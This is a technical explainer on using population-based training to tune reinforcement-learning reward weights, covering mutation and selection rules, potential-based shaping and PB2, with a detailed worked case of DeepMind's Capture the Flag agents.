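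A reasonable-looking list can also be far from the best one. The survey describes a reward written by Eureka, the language-model system, that correlated at −0.26 with the human-written reward for the same task. The Eureka reward still scored 1.45 on a scale where the human-written reward scores 1.

The designer also decides how finely to divide the reward terms. If scoring and conceding a goal share one weight, PBT cannot change the balance between attack and defence. Liu and colleagues gave scoring and conceding separate weights. In Capture the Flag, separate weights for an agent's own captures and its teammate's captures let PBT adjust how much the agent gained from helping. But PBT has to tune every extra weight with a limited number of trials.

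### Signs and starting ranges

Most PBT searches mutate a weight by multiplying it by a positive number, such as 0.8 or 1.2. This can never turn a reward into a penalty or take a weight exactly to zero. In Capture the Flag, the designers chose the sign of each weight, and PBT changed only its size. If they had chosen a wrong sign, PBT could at best have made the weight very small. Reducing a weight to a thousandth of its value takes 31 consecutive cuts of 20 per cent.

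A run may not have time to move a weight far from its starting value. With at most about 450 changes along a lineage and a 5 per cent chance of mutation each time, a Capture the Flag weight would mutate about 22 times. Getting from 0.1 to 10 takes 26 increases and no decreases. Large differences between weights therefore have to come mainly from the starting values. Jaderberg and colleagues drew these from a range of 0.1 to 10 on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 0.1 and 1 was as likely as one between 1 and 10. Thirty agents with 13 weights each can cover that range for any single weight, but they cover very few of the combinations.

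Raising or lowering a weight by 20 per cent at each step also biases it slightly downward, because an increase followed by a decrease leaves 96 per cent of the original value. After 11 of each, the weight has lost more than a third of its size, even without selection. Multiplying by 0.8 or 1.25 instead removes the bias.

Wang and colleagues instead added or subtracted 0.1 when they mutated the values in their reward networks, so a value could cross zero. But a step of 0.1 hardly affects a weight of 10 and completely changes a weight of 0.001. A designer who does not know whether an event should earn a reward or a penalty could also list it twice, once with each sign, and let PBT adjust the two weights separately.

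One version of the PBT code in Ray, a library for running many training jobs at once, includes a step that multiplies a setting by 0.8 and drops the fraction from the result if the setting is stored as an integer. A weight entered as 1 instead of 1.0 would become 0 at that step, and no later multiplication could restore it. The same code lets users supply their own mutation rule.

### Why ratios say more than absolute values

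Multiplying every reward weight by ten does not change which policy is best. It can still change how the agent learns, in ways that depend on the algorithm:

- In the simplest policy-gradient methods, it has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. Common optimisers such as RMSProp and Adam largely cancel this, because they divide each update by the recent size of the gradients.
- Many algorithms add a bonus for keeping actions random, and a setting called the entropy cost determines its size. Larger rewards make this bonus less important. If an agent chooses between actions worth 1 and 0 with an entropy cost of 1, the best policy picks the better action 73 per cent of the time. With rewards of 10 and 0, it does so 99.995 per cent of the time, just as if the entropy cost had fallen to 0.1.
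- If the algorithm rescales returns to a standard size before learning from them, the change has no effect.

PBT usually also mutates the learning rate and the entropy cost, so two members with very different reward weights may be training in almost the same way. For example, a player with a goal weight of 8 and a ball weight of 0.04 has the same priorities as one with weights of 1 and 0.005. If the weights generally rise during a run, this may only mean that less random behaviour worked better. The designer can reduce this ambiguity by fixing one weight at 1, or by dividing all the weights by that one when analysing the results.

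Even the ratios between weights can mislead if the agent collects reward from the terms at different rates, as with the football player that did better by chasing the ball than by passing. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example, in which a bicycle-riding agent can collect so much reward for staying balanced that it rides in circles instead of risking a turn towards its destination. It therefore helps to record each term's average contribution per episode as well as its weight.

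### A discount factor for each term

The terms can also differ in how far ahead the agent looks. Liu and colleagues gave each term k its own discount factor, so that the agent maximises:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma_k^t\, \phi_{k,t}\right]$$

With the common discount factor of 0.99 in the earlier football example, chasing the ball was worth 0.63 and a pass that led to a later goal only 0.05. With the same weights but discount factors of 0.998 for goals and 0.9 for the ball, the pass is worth 0.55 and the chase at most 0.10. The player can still learn from the ball reward over the next few steps, and those short-term returns are easier to estimate. Liu and colleagues let PBT tune these discount factors along with the weights, and the discount factors diverged during training.

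The method needs a separate estimate of future reward for each term, and it doubles the number of settings to tune. It also makes the weights harder to interpret. A term that adds w to the reward on every step has a total value of w/(1 − γ), so lowering its discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces that total as much as dividing its weight by ten.

Discount factors (γ) need their own mutation rule. Raising 0.99 by 20 per cent gives 1.19, which would make the agent value later rewards more than earlier ones. Liu and colleagues kept the values within fixed limits, and Isaac Sim has a separate mutation function for discounts. Another option is to mutate 1 − γ. Increasing that by 20 per cent changes γ from 0.99 to 0.988.

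### Terms that leave the best policy unchanged

The weight of a potential-based term, which pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′, cannot change which policy is best. Over an episode of T steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence its starting position, so the term changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking. Multiplying the term by a weight only replaces Φ with a larger or smaller potential.

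A small example based on the work of Ng and colleagues shows the difference. A bicycle rides along a row of positions to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 100, and each earlier move earns −1. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for every move forward. Riding forward and back now earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, another round trip before finishing always increases the total reward. If the potential instead rises by 3 with each position, a move back loses the extra 3, and a round trip earns −2, as it did originally. Randløv and Alstrøm made this mistake in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

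Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their analysis to describe all reward changes that leave the best policies intact.

A potential-based term does affect learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several algorithms, such a term has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is. A good potential is therefore a rough guess at the value of each situation. For a grid where moves succeed 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total penalty for the moves still needed.

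In PBT, these terms limit the damage that a bad mutation can do, but they have complications. If a term has its own discount factor, the formula must use that factor and change when it mutates, or the potentials no longer cancel. Changing the term's weight also shifts the correct value of every situation, so a copied agent has to relearn its estimates even though the best policy is the same. Finally, as Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note, the original guarantee is for a single agent. In football, the added term would not change a player's best response to fixed opponents, but it could change how those opponents learn and therefore change the best response.

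The best-known PBT searches have mostly used terms without this protection. One of Liu and colleagues' football terms rewards a player for its speed towards the ball but doesn't penalize it for moving away, the same flaw as in the bicycle reward. They knew that such terms lead to bad play if their weights are too large, and relied on selection by match results to limit the weights.

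## Running the loop: train, compare, copy and mutate

Once the designer has chosen the final measure, the reward terms and the starting ranges, the population can begin training. Every member runs the same loop:

```
give every member a new network and random settings, including reward weights
for each member, in parallel, until training ends:
    train the network on the member's own internal reward
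    update the member's estimate of the final measure
    save the network, settings and estimate where other members can read them
    if the member has trained long enough since its last comparison:
        compare its estimate with those of other members
        if the selection rule finds it too weak:
            copy a stronger member's network and settings    (copy step)
            randomly change some of the copied settings      (mutation step)
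            wait before the next comparison
return the network with the best final measure
```

Each member trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't use the other members' scores. The same training games can be used to estimate the final measure. In their 2017 experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues averaged over each member's last ten episodes. They waited 1 million to 10 million steps between comparisons so that learning had time to change the agent's behavior.

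The copy step overwrites everything the weaker member has learned. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, also copy the optimiser's state, which includes running averages of past gradients. The member's score has to change too, because right after copying the member plays exactly like the donor. It should either take the donor's score estimate or be evaluated again. A running average of the old network's scores would make it look weak, and the next comparison might replace it again unnecessarily.

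The loop doesn't need a central program. Members can write their files to shared storage and read one another's, so a slow or interrupted machine delays only its own member. However, comparing members' latest results favours those that have had more training. Reward weights hardly affect how long a training step takes, so this matters mainly when PBT also mutates settings such as the batch size. Xu and colleagues compare members after equal running time, while DexPBT compares its robot hands after equal numbers of simulation steps.

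### Two runs that each solve half a problem

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the loop with a problem small enough to work by hand. Two parameters, θ₀ and θ₁, stand in for the network, and the true objective is:

$$Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$$

The best possible value is 1.2, when both parameters are zero. Training can't use this formula. It follows the gradient of a weighted version:

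$$\hat{Q} = 1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2)$$

The weights h₀ and h₁ stand in for reward weights, and Q is the final measure. The two runs, A and B, have weights [1, 0] and [0, 1] respectively. Both start with their parameters at 0.9, where Q is −0.42.

On its own, run A moves θ₀ to zero but never changes θ₁, because θ₁ has no weight. Its Q therefore can't rise above 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. Run B gets stuck at the same value, with the parameters swapped.

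Now let the weaker run copy the stronger one's parameters every four steps while keeping its own weights. Suppose each step shrinks a parameter by 20 per cent if its weight is 1, and chance decides ties:

| Steps | Run A: θ₀, θ₁ | Q | Run B: θ₀, θ₁ | Q | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.90 | −0.42 | 0.90, 0.90 | −0.42 | Both train |
| 4 | 0.37, 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90, 0.37 | 0.25 | B copies A |
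| 8 | 0.15, 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.93 | A copies B |
| 12 | 0.15, 0.37 | 1.04 | 0.37, 0.15 | 1.04 | B copies A |
| 16 | 0.06, 0.37 | 1.06 | 0.15, 0.15 | 1.15 | |

After eight steps, run B is already far past 0.39. It inherited A's progress on θ₀ and added its own on θ₁, although neither run trained on the true objective.

In Jaderberg and colleagues' version, the run that copies also changes its reward weights slightly, but they found that most of the improvement came from copying. The benefit of copying depends on the two runs keeping different weights. PBT normally copies the settings too, so B would take on the weights [1, 0] and both runs would stall below 0.39. Mutation would then have to make the weights differ again. If it raised B's second weight from 0 to 0.1, B would reach 0.49 after the next four steps. Multiplying that weight by 1.2 would leave it at zero and B would remain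 stuck.

The example makes the method look better than it is in two ways. First, a parameter with no weight keeps its value, whereas a neural network may lose a skill that no longer earns reward. Second, every useful change shows up in Q within four steps, so the wrong run never wins the comparison for long.

### Who copies whom

In 2017, Jaderberg and colleagues used three selection rules. In truncation selection, they ranked the population, and each member in the bottom 20 per cent copied a random member of the top 20 per cent. In a binary tournament, each member picked another at random and copied it if its score was higher. The third rule also compared random pairs, but a member copied the higher scorer only if Welch's t-test showed that the difference in scores was unlikely to be due to chance.

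A tournament replaces about half the population in each round, compared with a fifth under truncation, because a randomly chosen rival has the higher score about half the time. But the best member spreads at a similar speed under both rules, since it gains about one copy per round at first and its descendants then do the same. In a population of 40, its descendants could take over in seven or eight rounds if they stayed ahead. The main difference is in the middle of the ranking, where truncation neither copies nor replaces 60 per cent of members. Both rules keep copying even when all members are equally good, which the t-test largely prevents.

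Truncation did slightly better than the tournament when the 2017 team trained image generators, and their early tests on Atari games suggested the same. They call truncation a robust choice but say the question needs more work. For football, Liu and colleagues paired members at random, and a member copied the other if its predicted win rate against that member fell below 47 per cent.

A rule can also favour better members without a fixed cut-off. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) mathematically analyses a version in which the probability of copying a member is proportional to e^F, where F is its final measure. The units of F therefore matter. A member with a win rate of 0.6 is only 1.22 times as likely to be copied as one with 0.4, but if F is a score in points, a member with 600 is almost always copied over one with 400.

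Standard PBT mutates a member's settings only after a copy, so a member that is slightly behind must either keep its settings or lose its network. In Xu and colleagues' version, a member in the bottom quarter keeps its network but gets new settings if it trails the best member by a moderate amount, and it copies a stronger network only if the gap is large. They chose this because validation scores are noisy and frequent copying makes the population too uniform. With eight language models, their method beat eight independent runs with the same compute on all four benchmarks they tried. They tuned learning settings rather than reward weights, but noisy scores cause the same trouble for both.

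Copying reduces diversity because a lineage that dies out cannot return. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments. In each, every final agent descended from a single starting agent, although several large families had survived for much of the run. In a reward search, the final weights may therefore all trace back to one random draw.

PBT performs worst with small populations. In the Atari experiments, which also tuned a reward coefficient, a population of 10 scored 1,511 on Amidar with PBT and 1,742 with random search. With a population of 80, PBT scored 3,018 and random search 2,055. Each score is an average of three repetitions. Across their experiments, the 2017 team found that 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent gains.

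### Perturbing, resampling and mixing

The usual mutation multiplies a reward weight by 0.8 or 1.2. This keeps the new weights close to a set that has already worked, but the weights change slowly. Drawing a new value from the original starting range instead allows a change of any size within that range, but loses the progress made through selection so far.

Resampling is reasonable for one weight at a time. If the starting range runs from 0.1 to 10 on a logarithmic scale, a new draw has about a 30 per cent chance of landing within a factor of two of a good value near the middle. The chance that 13 draws all land that close is about one in six million. A designer could therefore perturb the weights most of the time and occasionally resample a single one.

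Larger factors are a compromise. For the image generators, Jaderberg and colleagues multiplied learning rates by 2 or 0.5, so four steps in the same direction were enough for a tenfold change. An increase followed by a decrease also returns the rate to its original value, whereas 1.2 followed by 0.8 leaves it 4% lower. Xu and colleagues also balance increases and decreases, by drawing a random factor and then either multiplying or dividing by it.

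The number of settings that change at once matters too. Perturbation altered every setting in the 2017 experiments, but in Capture the Flag each setting had only a 5 per cent chance of changing. Changing more settings at once explores faster, but a helpful change to one reward weight may then come with several harmful ones, and selection can only keep or reject the whole set.

Liu and colleagues mixed the two members' settings before mutating them. The weaker member copied the stronger one's whole network, but for each setting a coin flip decided whether it took the stronger member's value or kept its own. Unlike copying a complete set, mixing can combine good weights from two lineages.

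It can also create a bad set from two good ones. Suppose one football player has a goal weight of 1 and a ball weight of 0.0005, and another has weights of 10 and 0.005. Both have the same priorities, and under the discounting in the earlier example, both prefer a pass that leads to a goal to chasing the ball. A child that inherits the goal weight of 1 from the first and the ball weight of 0.005 from the second would chase the ball. Fixing the goal weight at 1 in every member removes this problem because it puts the other weights on the same scale across the population.

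Mixing also changes the weights much more than a typical mutation does. If all 13 weights differ between the two members, the chance of inheriting the donor's complete set is 1 in 8,192. Mixing changes the weights less as the members become more alike.

### Letting a statistical model choose

Random mutation makes little use of the population's past results. If five members have tried a large collision penalty and all got worse, the next mutation is just as likely to raise the penalty again. *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts, 2020) introduces PB2, which keeps PBT's copy step but is designed to learn from these past results. PB2 is one of the methods in Eimer and colleagues' comparison.

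After each interval, PB2 records every member's settings and how much its score improved. It fits a Gaussian process to these records. For any new settings x, this model gives a predicted improvement μ(x) and a measure of uncertainty σ(x). PB2 then picks:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\left[\mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)\right]$$

The constant β controls how much weight PB2 gives to uncertainty. With β = 1, settings with a predicted gain of 4 and an uncertainty of 3 beat settings with a gain of 5 and an uncertainty of 1. Records count for less as they age, since good settings may change during training. When several members need new settings at once, PB2 lowers the uncertainty around each choice before making the next, so the members don't all get the same settings.

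Parker-Holder and colleagues tested PB2 on four simulated control tasks, such as walking and landing a probe. Each agent trained for a million steps, with a comparison every 50,000. They tuned four learning settings and report the median of ten repetitions:

| Task | Agents | Random search | PBT | PB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 234 | 223 | 276 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 4 | 161 | 159 | 235 |
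| Hopper | 4 | 1,638 | 1,492 | 2,346 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 4 | 8,094 | 8,893 | 8,179 |
| BipedalWalker | 8 | 240 | 277 | 291 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 175 | 247 | 275 |

With four agents, PBT did worse than random search on three of the four tasks. One explanation from Parker-Holder and colleagues is that steps of 20 per cent are too small to reach good settings, so PBT needs more starting values to cover the range. When they repeated BipedalWalker with a badly chosen range for the batch size, PB2 still reached a median of 203, while PBT's median fell to −12. With 16 agents and the original range, both methods did very well, though PB2 was more efficient.

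PB2's average loss per choice, compared with the best possible choice, provably shrinks towards zero as training continues, provided the effects of the settings change slowly. The proof also assumes that the improvement in each interval depends only on the time and the current settings. In reality, the improvement also depends on what the network has already learned, so the guarantee doesn't cover a reward weight that helps now but causes trouble later.

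The original PB2 models only continuous settings and picks categories at random. Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues (2021) extended it in *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* by adding a bandit algorithm that learns which categories work. One variant, PB2-Mult, fits a separate model for each category, while another, PB2-Mix, fits a single model that can share information between categories. On seven Procgen games with four agents each, they tuned the type of image alteration along with several continuous settings. With the original PB2's average test score set to 100, PBT scored 86, PB2-Mult 105 and PB2-Mix 112. The difference between PB2-Mix and PB2 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

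For rewards, a category could be whether an event earns a reward, a penalty or nothing, which multiplication cannot change. Neither paper tested this or any reward weight. The model would also have little data for thirteen reward weights, since four agents with 20 comparisons provide only about 80 records. A large population with a fast simulator provides plenty of records, but the model takes longer to run as they accumulate. The 2021 paper suggests that ordinary PBT may be better there, because random changes can cover the range well enough.

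### How far mutation can carry a weight

If each mutation multiplies a weight by 1.2 or 0.8, four increases in a row roughly double the weight, and 13 raise it about tenfold. Eleven decreases in a row reduce it to less than a tenth.

At a 5 per cent mutation rate, each weight changes about 22 times in 450 mutation steps. If a weight had no effect on selection, these changes would typically leave it at 64 per cent of its starting value. About two-thirds of such weights would end between 0.25 and 1.65 times their starting value. About 14 per cent would at least double, but only one in 460 would rise tenfold. A weight that falls by a third may therefore just not matter much.

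Selection can favour lineages in which a useful weight happens to rise. But it acts on whole agents, so the same few copy decisions select for all 13 weights, the learning settings and the network at once.

450 is also an upper limit, because standard PBT mutates only after copying. Suppose a fifth of the members copy another member at each comparison, and a member that has just copied is as likely as any other to leave descendants. A lineage then goes through about 90 copy steps in 450 comparisons, and each weight changes four or five times. Even if all five changes were increases, the weight would rise only 2.5-fold.

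PBT then relies mostly on selecting among the starting values. How well this works depends on how many weights need to be right at once. Suppose there are 30 members, the starting range is 0.1 to 10, and good values lie near the middle of it. The chance that at least one member starts with two particular weights both within a factor of two of their good values is 94 per cent. For three weights it is 56 per cent, and for 13 it is practically zero. So PBT can find a good region if two or three weights matter and the rest can take almost any value. If many weights matter, the designer needs a narrower starting range, more members, or larger and more frequent mutations.

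Mutation can find a good reward coefficient much more easily when the starting range is narrow. In their Atari experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues narrowed the search before training by starting the coefficient between 0.25 and 1, since earlier experience had shown that very low values rarely worked. Eight increases are enough to cross that range, so mutation could move the coefficient from a poor start to a good value.

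### What a change of reward does to the copied agent

A copied network has learned under the donor's reward weights, but mutation then changes the weights it will train on next. The policy can keep playing as before, but other parts of the agent are out of date.

Most of these agents contain a value estimate, which predicts the return from a situation or an action. Suppose a football player receives a reward of 0.01 for every step towards the ball and can continue indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. If mutation raises the ball weight to 0.012, the correct value becomes 1.2, but the copied estimate is still 1. In Liu and colleagues' algorithm, the policy learns by moving towards actions with high estimated value, so it continues to learn partly from the old reward until the estimate adjusts.

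How quickly the value estimate catches up depends on the discount factor and on how many steps of real reward each update uses. At a discount factor of 0.99, if each update uses one step of real reward and the old estimate for everything after it, a full pass of updates removes only 1 per cent of the error, and halving the error takes 69 passes. With 40 steps of real reward, the length Liu and colleagues used, it takes two. At a discount factor of 0.9, even one-step updates halve the error in seven passes.

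Separate value estimates for each reward term can avoid much of this delay. For a fixed policy, the total value is a weighted sum:

$$V_w(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k V_k(s)$$

If each V_k predicts the discounted total of its unweighted reward term, the agent can use a new weight immediately. It still has to relearn these predictions when a discount factor changes or when the policy changes in response to the new weights.

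Stored experience causes a related problem. Some algorithms keep a replay buffer, which stores past situations, actions and rewards for repeated use. After a copy, the buffer still holds games played by the weaker network, with rewards calculated under the old reward weights. Liu and colleagues therefore paused an agent's learning after a copy until its buffer had refilled with new games.

The rewards themselves are easy to correct if the program stores the value of every reward term instead of only the weighted sum. When the agent reuses an old step, the program multiplies the stored terms by the current weights and adds them up. This relabelling is exact, because the weights don't affect whether the player scored or moved towards the ball. The stored terms also take little memory. Thirteen of them need about 52 bytes, while one of the 84-by-84-pixel colour images that the Capture the Flag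 agents saw needs about 21,000.

Relabelling becomes essential if members share their experience. Doulazmi and colleagues describe SEARL, a method in which the whole population uses one replay buffer to learn more from each simulated step. If members have different reward weights, each must calculate its own rewards from the shared games. The actions still come from other policies, so the learning algorithm must be able to learn from them.

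Algorithms that train only on recent games, such as the one used for Capture the Flag, discard outdated rewards within a few updates. Their value estimates still need time to adjust, and the optimiser may too. If resampling a weight makes the gradients ten times larger, an optimiser such as Adam can at first take steps several times too large, because its running average of past gradient sizes is slow to catch up. Changing the weight by 20 per cent causes much less disruption.

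For these reasons, a member may get worse just after a mutation even if its new weights are better. Jaderberg and colleagues' 1,000-game wait in Capture the Flag gives learning time to take effect. Borghi and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which learning settles completely under each set of settings before selection acts. They prove that, under further conditions, the population's average settings then move towards the best ones. A deep network mid-training is far from settled, so the result supports waiting but doesn't show how long to wait.

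The donor also needs a waiting period. An agent that has just copied its parent is as strong as the parent, whatever its mutated reward weights, because it hasn't yet learned from them. If others could copy it immediately, untested weights would spread just because the agent had inherited a strong network. Liu and colleagues therefore required an agent to train on 400 million frames after it last copied another agent before others could copy it.

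## A worked run: Capture the Flag

DeepMind's Capture the Flag project ran this loop on 30 agents, each with 13 reward weights. Jaderberg and colleagues described the experiment in a 2018 preprint, and *Science* published a later version in 2019. The preprint lists nearly every setting, so readers can follow the search and ask how much it contributed to the agents' success.

### The game and the agents

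Two teams of two start at opposite ends of a map, each with a flag at its base. A player picks up the other team's flag by touching it and captures it by carrying it home. The capture counts only if the player's own flag is at its base, so a team that neglects defence can be left holding a flag it can't score with. Players can also tag opponents. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and is sent back to its base after a delay. A teammate can pick up the dropped flag, or a defender can return it by touching it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

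The agents play a modified version of Quake III Arena, a shooting game. Each match takes place in a newly generated indoor maze or one of 1,000 outdoor landscapes, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. The agent receives the image a human player would see, at 84 by 84 pixels, and the points it earns. Fifteen times a second, it picks one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. It has no map and no way to communicate with its teammate outside the game.

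Jaderberg and colleagues called their agent FTW, short for "For The Win". Its network has two recurrent parts, which carry information from one step to the next. One updates every step and the other once every 5 to 20 steps, an arrangement the researchers call a temporal hierarchy. The network also has an external memory.

### Matches between near equals

For each match, a program drew one agent at random and then three more, with a preference for agents of similar skill. If P is the first agent's predicted probability of beating a candidate, the candidate's chance of joining the match was proportional to:

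$$\exp\left(-\frac{(P - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

A candidate that the first agent would beat 70 per cent of the time was about half as likely to join as an evenly matched one, and a candidate it would beat 90 per cent of the time was about one-eighteenth as likely. The program then split the four players into teams at random. 1,920 copies of the game ran at once. If each agent played 450,000 games, with four agents in each, the whole run took about 3.4 million games.

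Jaderberg and colleagues wanted matches with uncertain outcomes because an agent learns little from a match it is sure to win or lose. But this matchmaking pulls every agent's win rate towards 50%, however good the agent is, so win rate would have been a poor final measure. Elo ratings avoid this problem because they take account of who played whom.

The preprint states the two nested problems as a pair of objectives for each agent p:

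$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, w_p(\rho_{p,t})\right] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{outer}} = \mathbb{P}\left(\text{agent } p\text{'s team wins}\right)$$

Here ρ is the game event that the agent registers at step t, and w_p gives the agent's own reward weight for that event. Reinforcement learning optimizes the first objective and PBT optimizes the second, which treats a tie as a win or a loss with equal probability.

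With a discount factor of 0.99 and 15 steps a second, a reward at the end of the game would give an agent almost no signal about the first four and a half minutes. The reward for a capture 20 seconds away is discounted to 5 per cent of its value, and the reward for picking up a flag five seconds away is discounted to 47 per cent.

### Thirteen events and their weights

Quake III Arena has its own points system, which Jaderberg and colleagues used as the hand-written reward for their comparison agents. The FTW agents instead had a separate weight for each of the thirteen events, and the designers chose the sign of each weight.

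| Event | Default points | Sign of the FTW weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | 6 | + |
| Agent picks up the flag | 1 | + |
| Agent returns its team's flag | 1 | + |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 | + |
| Agent tags an opponent who does not | 1 | + |
| Teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
| Teammate picks up the flag | 0 | + |
| Teammate returns the flag | 0 | + |
| Opponent tags the agent while it has the flag | 0 | − |
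| Opponent tags the agent while it does not | 0 | − |
| Opponents capture the flag | 0 | − |
| Opponents pick up the flag | 0 | − |
| Opponents return their flag | 0 | − |

The default scheme awards no points for seven of the events, including all five that count against the agent's team. An agent trained on it earns as much from a 3–4 defeat as from a 3–0 win, if its own team's play is otherwise the same. It has a reason to defend only because tags and returned flags earn points, and because it can't capture a flag while its own team's flag is missing.

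Each FTW weight kept its sign and started at a random size between 0.1 and 10, drawn on a logarithmic scale. The median starting size was therefore 1 for every event, so a typical agent's initial reward for a pickup was about as large as its reward for a capture. Under the default points, a capture is worth six times as much as a pickup.

The preprint's formula contains a single random factor and does not specify whether an agent drew it once or separately for each event. Separate draws are the more natural reading. With one draw, all thirteen of an agent's weights would have started at the same size, and only mutation could have changed their ratios.

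After a copy, each inherited value had a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by 20 per cent. For the update period of the slower recurrent part, the program instead drew a new whole number from 5 to 20. In the full agent, PBT tuned the thirteen reward weights and eight other settings, including the learning rate and the entropy cost. After a mutation, the agent had to play 1,000 games before its settings could change again.

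Jaderberg and colleagues write that this search removes the need for manual reward shaping, but it only removed the need to choose thirteen reward weights. The designers still decided which events could earn a reward, whether each was good or bad, and what range the search would start from.

### The 70 per cent rule

The program periodically picked a second agent for each agent and used their ratings to predict the result of a match between two copies of one and two copies of the other. According to the preprint, the first agent copied the second if its own estimated win probability was "less than 70%". This threshold is hard to make sense of, because an agent with a 60% chance of winning would copy a weaker one.

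The 70 per cent threshold makes sense if it refers to the other agent's chance of winning, so that an agent copies only when its own chance is below 30 per cent. Read literally, the rule would also apply to evenly matched agents, which each have a 50 per cent chance, and an agent with a 65 per cent chance would replace its network with a weaker agent's. That contradicts the rest of the sentence, where the agent that copies is the "losing" one and the agent it copies is the "better" one.

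The two readings imply very different rates of copying and mutation. With two copies on each team, a win probability of 70 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 74 rating points. Under the literal rule, an agent keeps its network only if it leads by at least that much, so copying would happen at almost every comparison between similar agents. Under the other reading, an agent copies only when it is more than 74 points behind. Copying and the mutation that comes with it would be rare whenever the agents' ratings were close, and a lineage would go through far fewer than the roughly 450 changes the waiting period allows.

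Other accounts do not resolve the question. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's own summary of the *Science* version, gives no threshold. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), a survey, says an agent copies another if its team "cannot win" against the other's. It gives a 70 per cent win rate as the example, but again it is unclear whose win rate this is. In DeepMind's later football project, Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 47 per cent, so an agent could copy only a higher-rated one. That project adapted its training method from Capture the Flag and shares two authors with it, which makes the literal reading less likely but does not show what the Capture the Flag code did. Anyone who repeats the experiment should write the rule so that agents can copy only stronger ones, and record how often they copy.

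### How the reward weights moved

The preprint plots three of the thirteen weights during training. The weight on picking up the opposing flag was large early in the run and later fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opposing team both roughly doubled.

The agents' behaviour changed over the same period. To measure this, Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded games into two-second clips and described each step of a clip with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether a teammate was visible. They then used a program to sort the clips into 32 groups, some of which matched tactics that human players would recognise. Agents began waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear early in training. They followed teammates very often midway through training, then mostly stopped. Towards the end, they again defended their home base more often.

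Jaderberg and colleagues note that the late return of defence is consistent with the larger penalty for opposing captures. The link is plausible, since a larger penalty gives an agent more reason to guard its base. But they did not test it, for example by holding the penalty constant and checking whether defence still came back. It might have, because every opponent had become better at stealing flags by late in the run, so a careless team would have lost more reward even under an unchanged penalty. The learning settings were also changing. Behaviour can change a lot for reasons other than reward weights, as with the rise and fall of teammate-following, which the preprint does not link to any weight.

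The changes in the weights are also weaker evidence of selection than they look. In a run with the maximum number of mutations, about one weight in seven, or roughly two of the thirteen, would at least double by chance. Jaderberg and colleagues show only three weights, perhaps because their changes were the easiest to explain. Since the agents copy one another, agreement among all 30 is closer to one observation than to 30. The plot also shows relative sizes, so if each value is a share of the total, the fall in one large weight would raise the others' shares even if those weights never mutated. If the agents learned to pick up flags more often, pickups may have contributed as much to their reward as before, despite the smaller weight.

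Still, the direction of the changes makes sense. A beginner rarely captures a flag, but it may touch one by accident, and a large reward for doing so teaches it to find the opposing base. Once it can do that reliably, the same reward can distract it from getting the flag home or protecting its own. Fixed weights can't adapt to this shift, which is the best argument that the schedule itself helped.

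### Against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games took part in five tournaments of eight players. Each person first played two games against scripted bots, then seven games with randomly assigned teammates and opponents, who could be people or agents. The participants could not talk to one another and did not know which players were agents. Jaderberg and colleagues called the best fifth of the participants "strong" and the rest "average".

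Teams of two FTW agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won just 5 per cent of the time. According to the rating curve in Jaderberg et al. (2019), the agents passed the average participants after about 100,000 games and the strong ones after about 180,000, less than halfway through training.

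Some of this advantage came from faster and more accurate tagging. Agents took 258 milliseconds on average to try to tag an opponent who had just appeared, compared with 559 for people. They hit 80 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people. In the preprint, Jaderberg and colleagues made the agents miss more often without retraining them. At 40 per cent accuracy, the agents still beat a team of mid-level bots about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent at their normal accuracy. For the 2019 version, they trained agents that saw the game with a 267-millisecond delay. Strong players won 21 per cent of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12 per cent.

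Two professional games testers were harder to beat. They played together, could talk freely, and faced the same pair of agents for hours. On one fixed map, they drew the agents' usual routes and learned to avoid them, and after six hours they won consistently. When the map changed every game, they found no reliable strategy and won 25 per cent of the time. The agents had fixed habits that opponents from their own population had not exploited, so there was little selection pressure to remove them.

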